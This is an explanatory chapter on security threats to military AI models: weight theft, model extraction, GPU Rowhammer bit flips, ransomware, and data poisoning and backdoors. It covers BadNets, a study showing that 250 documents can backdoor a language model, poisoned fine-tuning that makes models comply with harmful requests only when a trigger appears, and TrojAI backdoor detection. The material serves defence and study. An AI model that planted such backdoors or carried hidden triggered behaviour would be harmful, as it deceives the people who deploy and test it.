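The enemy can also test a stolen detector without any mathematics, by photographing its own tanks under different nets, from different heights and in different weather, and counting how often the detector finds them. If the copy finds 90 out of 100 uncovered tanks but only 35 out of 100 under one of the nets, the enemy knows which net to buy. The drone's owner has no record of the test because it was run on the enemy's copy. Someone who has copied a headquarters' language model could similarly feed it invented reports to see which ones change its recommendations,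 although the results would be less reliable without the headquarters' own data and instructions.

An enemy who steals a model may also be able to recover some of its training data. Smith and Ingram describe work by Fredrikson and colleagues, who reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model. That result does not prove that an enemy could recover aerial images of vehicles from a stolen detector. The enemy could much more easily read the detector's list of classes and learn which vehicles the army has trained its drones to look for.

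The stolen copy becomes less useful when the owner retrains the model on new images, because a net that fooled the old version may not fool the new one. An owner who suspects theft should therefore replace the model early, even if the original still works. RAND researchers judged that hiding real objects from military AI is harder than the academic literature implies, so a method that fools the copy may still fail in the field.

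### Encryption and protected hardware

Encryption at rest scrambles the stored file so that nobody can use it without the key. It protects well against someone who steals a disk or backup tape, but much less against an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to open the file, because the server decrypts the file for that account.

Encryption at rest also stops protecting a model when it is run, because a processor normally needs the unencrypted numbers to do its arithmetic. Smith and Ingram point to the Hermes attack, in which researchers with physical access to a computer extracted entire models from the unencrypted traffic to its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's calculations.

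Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside an enclave, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. Before releasing the key, the owner's key server requires attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. Anthropic has published design principles for such systems in a white paper with the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. An enclave can also protect users' questions, which would interest an intelligence agency that rents a model from a company.

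RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the strategic next step, though it was not yet ready for production use. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues still found gaps in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They reported that Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and they found no mechanism in current products to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak the weights.

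The makers of commercial enclaves exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. This is the most serious gap for an armed force, because guards can protect the hardware in a data centre but not in a drone that has come down behind enemy lines.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND counted 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, an armed break-in and a military takeover of the building. RAND concluded that strong protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker who finds one forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected machine can bypass every other defence. In May 2025, a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

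Each of the five security levels (SL) matches one of RAND's attacker categories, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor login, software updates, backups, encryption where practical | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, records of every copy, guarded data centres | None specified |
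| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, monitoring of staff, regular comparison with a known good configuration | Two |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, checks on investors | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few permitted suppliers | Eight |

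The levels are rough benchmarks that RAND compiled from expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking SL3 is enough against any attacker to thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted the number of people with access to the weights kept in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

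An armed force can use most of these measures to protect a small detector, but not those that rely on the file being large. The levels cover only theft, so the force also has to protect against alteration, which an attacker may be able to do by sending in very little data.

### Progress towards the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart and colleagues represent, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its March 2026 draft standard concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Under the draft, companies would keep the weights in "weight enclaves" within an isolated network. Each is a group of machines in one facility, unlike the enclave inside a single processor. Companies would physically limit each weight enclave's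 outgoing bandwidth, and staff would have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted disks.

The task force acknowledges that this arrangement could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. It is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Defence ministries have an advantage because they already run security clearances and secure buildings.

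RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, is more optimistic. It sets out a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models, using one-way data links, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as specified. RAND now says such centres can be built with proven technology. The two assessments are compatible because the task force also has to accommodate training and research, where people constantly change the code. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim still needs testing in practice.

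The drawbacks of RAND's design are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A headquarters that asks one approved model about classified documents could probably accept those conditions, but a drone unit that needs a new detector every few weeks would find them much harder to accept, at least for the computers it uses to train the detectors.

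Governments are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the US standards institute NIST issued a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which analyses threats and security gaps and proposes basic measures. The draft responds to a White House call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, as the law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST's programme for a workshop on the subject (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's work for SL5.

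Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to steal this knowledge, and an employee could pass some of it on in a short conversation.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker may be able to copy what a model does without access to its file. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model to give the same answers. The outputs serve as training labels, which people would ordinarily have to supply for every image.

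A very simple model shows why answers reveal weights. Suppose its output is:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*

A linear model has *n* weights and one constant, *c*. Setting every input to zero reveals *c*, and then setting one input at a time to 1 reveals each weight, so *n* + 1 queries are enough to copy the model exactly. This method does not work on a real detector, which passes its inputs through many layers with nonlinear steps, such as thresholds, between them. The thief normally gets an imitation that agrees with the original on most inputs, especially those that resemble the queries.

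RAND includes two forms of this attack among its 38 routes: model extraction, an attempt to recover the model itself, and distillation, the training of another model on its outputs. The experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. Because of this risk, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 has to protect.

The main obstacle to imitating a military model is getting its outputs. A commercial chatbot is open to anyone with an account, but only the crew normally sees the output of a drone's detector. At 25 frames per second, however, an hour of flight produces 90,000 frames with the detector's boxes and labels drawn on them. An enemy who intercepts the video after the software has added the boxes, or breaks into the server where the unit archives it, can use those frames to train an imitation. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical,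 so they provide less variety than 90,000 unrelated images would. A language model on a ministry's network is more exposed, since thousands of staff may have accounts.

RAND's defences include a limit on the number of questions per account at SL3. An attacker can get round it by using many accounts, which is easy on a public service but harder on a military network, where every account belongs to a known person. At SL5 every answer has to take the same time, so that an attacker can't learn anything from delays. The owner can also withhold the confidence score that often accompanies each label, which gives someone trying to copy the model less to learn from. But drone crews may need that score to decide whether to look again at a faint shape.

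### Changing the weights, and what a signature can catch

An intruder with write access to the file can ruin the model by overwriting its weights at random, but the owner will soon notice. Careful changes are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. Smith and Ingram cite work by Zehavi and colleagues, who showed that simple changes to the weights can make a face recognition system fail only for particular people. A detector altered to miss only one type of launcher would likewise pass most tests.

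The standard defence is a cryptographic signature. The developer's computer runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before loading the file, the drone's computer calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different fingerprint, and an intruder who lacks the secret key cannot sign the new one. Smith and Ingram recommend either signatures or checksums, which are unsigned fingerprints. A checksum stored beside the file is much weaker than a signature, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the checksum too.

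A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the model is sound. If somebody tampered with the training images or the weights before signing, the signature will still be valid. A thief who obtains the secret key can sign any file. When engineers shrink a model for a drone by rounding its weights, they create a new file and have to sign it again. If an intruder altered the model during this conversion, the new signature will cover the altered version.

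A signature check also does not detect changes to the weights after they are loaded into the processor's memory, where a single wrong bit can ruin the model.

### How one bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent *e*, and ten give a fraction *m*. For ordinary values, the weight is:

*w* = (−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

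The weight 0.5 has *e* = 14, which is 01110 in binary, and *m* = 0. Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 raises *e* by 16 to 30, or 11110 in binary, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 to give 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly matters.

Most weights in a trained model are small, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 makes a weight enormous. The model multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds up the results, so one weight of 32,768 among thousands below 1 can outweigh all the others. The error then spreads through the later layers.

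In *Rowhammer* attacks, a program flips bits in memory that it has no permission to change. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows. Reading some rows many times in quick succession can make charge leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. Researchers had known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

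### The GPUHammer experiment

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They searched four of its many memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They then used four of these bits against five well-known image recognition models with 16-bit weights.

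The table shows the share of images each model classified correctly before and after one of these flips, which changed the first exponent bit of a weight.

| Model | Before (percent) | After (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 |

The images came from a public test with 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1 percent. After the flip, the models scored no better than that. A second flip in the same position had almost the same effect. Two other flips changed the fraction instead, and average accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

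These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, with the flip in a different weight each time. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of a model's accuracy. All 50 took about half an hour per model.

The experiment also depended on favourable conditions. The attacker's program had to share the card with the victim's, and a common memory manager had to give the victim memory that the attacker had just released. The researchers had switched off error correction. They found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. In models with 32-bit weights, none of the eight flipped bits fell in the critical position, though the researchers expected a longer search to find one that did.

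The closest military equivalent to this experiment is a contractor that trains or runs models on rented graphics cards. A drone's own computer normally runs only its owner's programs, so an outsider cannot start such an attack unless malicious software is already on board. An operator would also notice a model whose accuracy dropped to zero, and could restore it by reloading the file, because the attack changes only the copy in memory. A bit flip that caused a small, steady loss of accuracy would be more useful to an enemy, but the flips in the experiment either destroyed the model's accuracy or barely changed it.

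### Nvidia's advice and the attack that defeated it

Nvidia responded by advising customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. Researchers believe these cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The memory controller can then correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but three can cause it to "correct" the data wrongly. On the A6000, ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6.5 percent of the memory.

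GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three later attacks on graphics memory, gave an ordinary user control of the whole computer by altering the tables that record which program may use which part of the memory. That user could then copy or replace every model on the computer, as well as spoil one. ECC still stopped all three attacks, because they flipped too few bits for two to fall in the same group.

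The Toronto team removed that protection in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, the team produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as in the 2025 experiment. The flips included 387 pairs that ECC could not have repaired and two triples that it would probably have missed.

They then switched ECC on. About once an hour, an A6000 had an error it could not repair, and each one stopped the card until somebody reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. They also gained full control of the computer, partly because the card kept working for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. The team tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not offer the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended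 against Rowhammer* nevertheless gives the impression that the attack worked on all four cards with ECC on.

These errors also cause the card to permanently retire each affected row of memory and replace it with a spare. After nine unrepairable errors in one bank, or 512 in total, the card reports itself as defective. A persistent attacker might therefore be able to force an owner to replace expensive cards.

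Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about the flaw in April 2026. In August the company published new guidance in Security Notice 5873. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, passed the guidance on to its members. The flaw has no number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in general. Many organisations use that catalogue to decide what to repair, so some may overlook the flaw.

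ECC is still useful because it stops the simpler attacks and corrects natural errors. Keeping outsiders off the card is a stronger defence. The team noted in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing assigns whole cards to one customer, which prevents outsiders from placing data next to the victim's. But an attacker who wants control of the computer does not need another customer's data on the card. An insider with an ordinary account, or a malicious program that a developer installed by mistake, could be enough.

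### Ransomware and deletion

Encrypting a stored model does not protect it against ransomware, which can encrypt the already encrypted file again. A digital signature can only confirm that the file is no longer usable. Attackers who use a wiper destroy the data and do not intend to restore it, so paying them is pointless.

Ransomware and wipers can spread far beyond the intended victim, so a contractor could lose a stored detection model to an attack unrelated to the war. RAND cites estimates that the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that the NotPetya wiper cost its victims more than $10 billion in total. It also describes the SamSam ransomware, which had extorted $5.9 million by 2018 using flaws that had been public for years.

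Erasing the weights from a training server does not disable drones that already carry them. Crews can keep flying with the old model, but the army cannot improve it until the contractor rebuilds its computers. If the enemy changes its camouflage in the meantime, the drones will gradually get worse at recognizing targets.

### What recovery needs

The quickest way to recover is to restore the weights from a clean backup. RAND requires backup tools even at its lowest security level. The backup has to be out of the intruder's reach, so in practice at least one copy must be kept disconnected from the network. It also has to be older than the intrusion, and it can be hard to establish when the intrusion began if a spy was inside for months before the ransomware appeared. Staff can check each restored file against a separate record of the original fingerprints.

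If no clean copy of the weights survives, the owner has to train the model again. This requires the training images and labels, the program code, the public model the developers started from, and a record of the settings. A small detector can be trained quickly, but RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years. A training run of 5,000 GPU-years, for example, would take three months on 20,000 GPUs.

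Losing the training images is worse than losing the weights of a small model. To replace the images, an army needs drones, aircrew, the right vehicles in the right landscape, and people to draw thousands of boxes around the vehicles. Photographs of enemy equipment from an earlier stage of the war may be impossible to take again. Even with the same images, a retrained model will differ slightly from the old one because training usually involves random choices, so the army has to test it again before crews rely on it.

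Measures against theft can conflict with measures against destruction. Every backup is another copy to steal, and RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 attack routes. At SL5, RAND also forbids any spare means of recovering encryption keys, so an owner who loses the key also loses the model. That may be an acceptable risk for a small detector that can be retrained from safely stored images, but the owner of a model that took months to train needs to protect the key from loss as carefully as from theft.

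## Poisoned training data and backdoors

A signature on a weights file does not protect against data poisoning, because the developer signs a model that has already learned from the attacker's examples. An attacker who swaps labels at random only produces a bad model, and the developer will probably notice its low test score. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts such attacks by 34 traits. In the simplest ones, the attacker adds a trigger to part of the training data.

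### How a model learns a second rule

Suppose an army trains a model to recognise vehicles, using 1,000 photographs of tanks and 1,000 of trucks. An attacker copies 50 of the tank photographs, edits a white triangle onto the turret in each copy, labels the copies "truck" and adds them to the collection.

Without the triangle, the 50 mislabelled copies would do little harm. The recogniser would see 1,000 pictures of tanks labelled "tank" and 50 labelled "truck", and it would minimise its error by answering "tank" with about 95 percent confidence. Because the triangle appears only on the mislabelled copies, the recogniser can fit every label by answering "truck" when a picture of a tank includes the triangle.

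A drastically simplified recogniser shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs: *k* is 1 for a tank's shape and 0 for a truck's, and *m* is 1 if the triangle is present and 0 if it is not. The recogniser calculates a score *s* and turns it into the probability *p* that the vehicle is a truck:

*s* = 4 − 8*k* + *bm*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Before the poisoning, the triangle's weight *b* is zero. A truck scores 4, which gives *p* = 98.2 percent, and a tank scores −4, which gives 1.8 percent. For a marked tank with the false label "truck", the loss is *L* = −ln *p*, and its gradient is:

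∂*L*/∂*b* = −(1 − *p*)*m*

The gradient starts at about −0.98. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so *b* rises. Once *b* reaches 8, a marked tank scores 4 and the recogniser classifies it as a truck with 98.2 percent confidence. In unmarked photographs *m* is zero, so *b* affects neither the answer nor the error. These photographs therefore cannot lower *b* during training or reveal it in a test. In a real network, the second rule is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so training on unmarked photographs can disturb it.

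The attacker can also add correctly labelled photographs of soldiers and artillery marked with the triangle. The recogniser then learns that the triangle matters only on a tank, so the army is less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced backdoors of this kind in image recognition. They imagined a user who pays somebody else to train a model and accepts it if it does well enough on a private set of test images. The dishonest trainer has two goals:

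1. *A*(*F*_adv, *D*) ≥ *a*\*
2. *F*_adv(*x*) = *l*(*x*) ≠ *F*_honest(*x*), for every input *x* that contains the trigger

Here *F*_adv is the backdoored model, *F*_honest is the model an honest trainer would have delivered, and *A* is accuracy on the user's test images *D*. The user rejects any model that scores below *a*\*. The attacker chooses *l*(*x*), the label for a marked input *x*, which is "truck" for a marked tank. The user's test checks only the first goal, because none of the test images contains a triangle.

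Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and used one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a model read one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored models' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on clean data. On images with the trigger, the backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91 percent of the time. The attack worked even when images with the trigger made up only 10 percent of the training set.

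Researchers trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, which was meant to make the detector mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs (percent) | Marked stop signs read as speed limits (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 90.0 | Not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3 | 90.3 |
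| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2 | 93.7 |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph of the flat sign. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. In an image taken from a drone, a seven-metre tank might span 40 pixels. A one-metre-wide triangle on the tank would then span fewer than six, and mud or a net could hide part of it.

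A backdoor in a public detector may survive when an army downloads the model and adapts it. In the last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final three layers of the backdoored American model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting Swedish model was right 74.9 percent of the time on clean signs and 61.6 percent on marked ones. A model adapted from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, though Gu and colleagues did not try to make the Swedish model give a particular wrong answer.

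The attacker could strengthen the backdoor before the user retrained the network. Some of the network's units responded only to the trigger, and when the researchers multiplied the weights feeding those units by 20, accuracy on Swedish signs bearing the trigger fell to 45.1 percent. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 percent, which a careful user might have noticed. The user had left the network's earlier layers unchanged, as was common practice. An army that retrains every layer on its own images would alter more weights and might weaken the backdoor further.

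### The 250-document study

Spending 30 seconds on each image, one person could look through Shuvo and colleagues' 1,700 drone images in about 14 hours, but nobody can read all the text a large language model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of that text an attacker has to control. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

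Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1 percent, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest model in this study. Souly and colleagues suspected that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

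Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text of *T* tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 200 means each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 200 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the model with 13 billion weights. The attack failed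 with 100 documents.

In a headquarters, such a backdoor might make software that summarises intercepted messages return nonsense when a message contained the trigger phrase. The staff would notice at once and could read the message themselves. The result does not show that 250 documents could make a model quietly recommend the wrong target, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than one with a trillion weights.

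The researchers produced more harmful behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning, the shorter training in which a developer adapts a finished model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which an armed force can guard much more closely than the public web.

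The study also does not show whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that developers usually add later. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In one previous study, backdoors that made models output gibberish survived safety training, but the models had at most 7 billion weights. In another, backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers had inserted them after the first stage. In their own experiments, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

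*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned language model that misclassifies security alerts. If a military network relied on such a model to sort its alerts, the model could dismiss one that revealed an intruder. The paper cites earlier research for the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents, and does not independently confirm it.

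### Who could reach military training data

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that attackers may be able to poison training data without breaking into anything, by leaving corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Hershkovitz lists states, state-aligned groups, criminals, corporate competitors, insiders and people with few resources as plausible attackers. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the research. The memorandum is more useful for identifying possible attack routes than for estimating how often attackers use them.

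Public datasets are the most open of these routes. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses for pictures hosted on thousands of separate sites. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might also manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of a typical dataset for training language models. That 0.27 percent is about 1,700 times the share that the 250 documents took up in the largest model's training text.

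An attacker could use these routes more easily against a headquarters' language model than against a drone's detector. Everyday photographs contain few tanks, so an attacker who poisoned them would have little chance of teaching a detector to label a marked tank as a truck. The military images that do contain tanks are secret.

Labelling contractors see those images and can change the text files that record what is in them. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, but that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied poisoning the public web. An army can have two different firms label the same image and compare the results, which would expose a tank labelled as a truck.

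Comparing labels does not help against a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that testers built against a program that detects malicious PDF files. They added a trigger to some harmless files and kept the label "harmless". The program learned to associate the trigger with harmless files, so an attacker could then add the trigger to a malicious file to pass it off as harmless. For the vehicle recogniser, the equivalent would be correctly labelled images of real trucks with a white triangle on them.

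An enemy might be able to poison the training data without having access to it. If it painted triangles on its trucks for several months, the army's drones would photograph the trucks, and honest labellers would mark them as trucks. The enemy could later paint the same triangle on its tanks in the hope that the model would mistake them for trucks. This would cost little more than the paint, but it is conjecture, and the tank's shape might well outweigh the triangle because none of the training images would show the two together.

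A pre-trained model may also contain a backdoor put there by whoever trained it. Reese and colleagues mention a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers tried to get people to download a tampered model by giving it a name similar to a genuine model's. They also cite a report that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training, which suggests that even a junior employee can do damage.

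### How TrojAI tested backdoor detectors

The January 2026 report by Reese and colleagues is the final report of TrojAI, a US programme that studied whether a buyer can detect a backdoor in a finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020. The programme assumed that the buyer has the model but cannot inspect the data or the training, as may be the case for an army that buys a model from a contractor.

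The test team, led by NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. These included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error. The largest had 9 billion weights. In each round the team published some of the models so that researchers could develop backdoor detectors, and kept others secret. Researchers submitted their software, and NIST ran it on the secret models on isolated machines, where nobody could inspect the models by hand or send data out.

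The triggers became harder to detect over time. Some were coloured shapes that worked only on one kind of object, in one place or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole picture, as a photo filter does, so a detector that searched for a small patch would miss them. In the object detection tests, a trigger could also stop the model from drawing a box around an object. In one example, a model missed the one zebra with a patch on it but correctly boxed the rest of the herd. A reconnaissance drone with such a backdoor would draw no box around a tank that carried the trigger. This could be worse than labelling the tank a truck, because a crew may look twice at a truck in a tank column.

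The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

One of the two main approaches the TrojAI teams developed is weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. A program calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight and the spread of the weights, and learns from examples which combinations are typical of backdoored models. This approach is usually fast and requires no images.

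Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's answers to look for a backdoor trigger. A program takes clean pictures and uses the model's gradient to search for a small change that makes the model label, for instance, every tank as a truck. If a tiny patch does this on many different pictures, the model probably has a backdoor. The search takes much more computing power than weight analysis, but it can produce an approximate copy of the trigger as evidence.

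The table gives AUC scores for weight analysis by one team over seven rounds, and for trigger inversion by three teams over 17.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | No score in these rounds | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 0.95 and 0.99 | 1.00 in two rounds |
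| Malware and hostile network traffic | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | No score in these rounds | 1.00 from two teams |

Trigger inversion did clearly better than weight analysis on object detection, which is the closest of these tasks to a drone's work. Weight analysis also lost its usual speed advantage, taking 34 hours to get through all the models in that round. However, the trigger inversion scores somewhat overstate how well the method performs, because they cover only the rounds in which it worked acceptably.

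The perfect scores for large language models are weak evidence about real attacks, because the round had only 12 secret models and the testers had taught the backdoored ones fixed phrases. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" tended to complete the phrase when given the first word, which revealed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. Attackers can use an abstract topic or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and there are too many possible texts to search.

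Detectors that analyze weights were also less accurate on larger models, because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. The problem is worst when a large network does a simple task and has capacity to spare. A drone detector with 20 million weights and seven object classes might be such a case, although the report did not test one. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed substantial changes. Attackers can also rearrange the units inside a network without changing what it does, which disrupts programs that compare weights position by position. Sorting the weights first raised one team's score from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign models, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on another set of models.

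False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model that often confuses two vehicles looks much like one with a backdoor. Some clean models also have what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. If nearly all the training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows. Nobody planted that weakness, but an attacker who finds it can exploit it.

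A high AUC does not by itself make a detector useful to a buyer. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. In the TrojAI tests, where about half the models had backdoors, about nine in ten alarms would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 models in a public store had backdoors, the detector would catch nine of them and wrongly flag 99 clean models, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right. False alarms cause this problem for any detector when backdoors are rare. An army could still use one to choose which models to put through an expensive second test.

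Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also advise checking where data and models came from, filtering inputs while the system is running, and watching for odd behaviour afterwards, since no single safeguard is enough. They want more money for research on defences. They ran such a research programme themselves, so the request is unsurprising, but their results support it.

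### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored repairs by "fidelity":

fidelity = (*S*_before − *S*_after) / *S*_before × *A*_after / *A*_before

*S* is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, and *A* is accuracy on clean inputs. If a repair cuts *S* from 100 to 20 percent but lowers *A* from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

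In the image tests, pruning, which deletes suspicious weights, scored 0.52. It also badly damaged healthy models, which were then right only 51 percent of the time. A more elaborate method, which examined the network's internal signals for each picture and refused to classify suspicious pictures, scored 0.79. A version that corrected the signals instead of refusing to classify the picture scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). With this version, the attack succeeded on only 7 percent of marked images.

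That result depended on training the method on 288 example networks, half of them with known backdoors, and giving it 300 clean reference images. An army with one suspect detector would first have to build a similar collection. For large language models, the best score in a results table from December 2024 is 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone.

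Training a replacement is often the better choice for a small detector, but the army needs images it trusts, and the poisoned ones may still be in its collection. If it has recorded who supplied and labelled each image, it can exclude everything a suspect contractor supplied or labelled and train again. Retraining a large language model is much more expensive.

### Doubts about poisoning as a weapon

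Poisoning is hard to target because the attacker has to guess which data a developer will collect, and the poisoned examples have to survive filtering and deduplication. The attacker usually cannot test the finished model. For the backdoor to protect a tank, somebody must also paint the right mark on it, perhaps years later, and the drone overhead must be running the affected version of the model. Each painted tank also gives the other side another chance to notice the pattern.

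Retraining makes the result even less certain. Armies have to update their detectors anyway, and experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues suggest that later clean training can weaken a backdoor. But it does not reliably remove one. If the developer keeps adding new pictures to the old collection, every new round of training includes the poisoned examples and can renew the backdoor.

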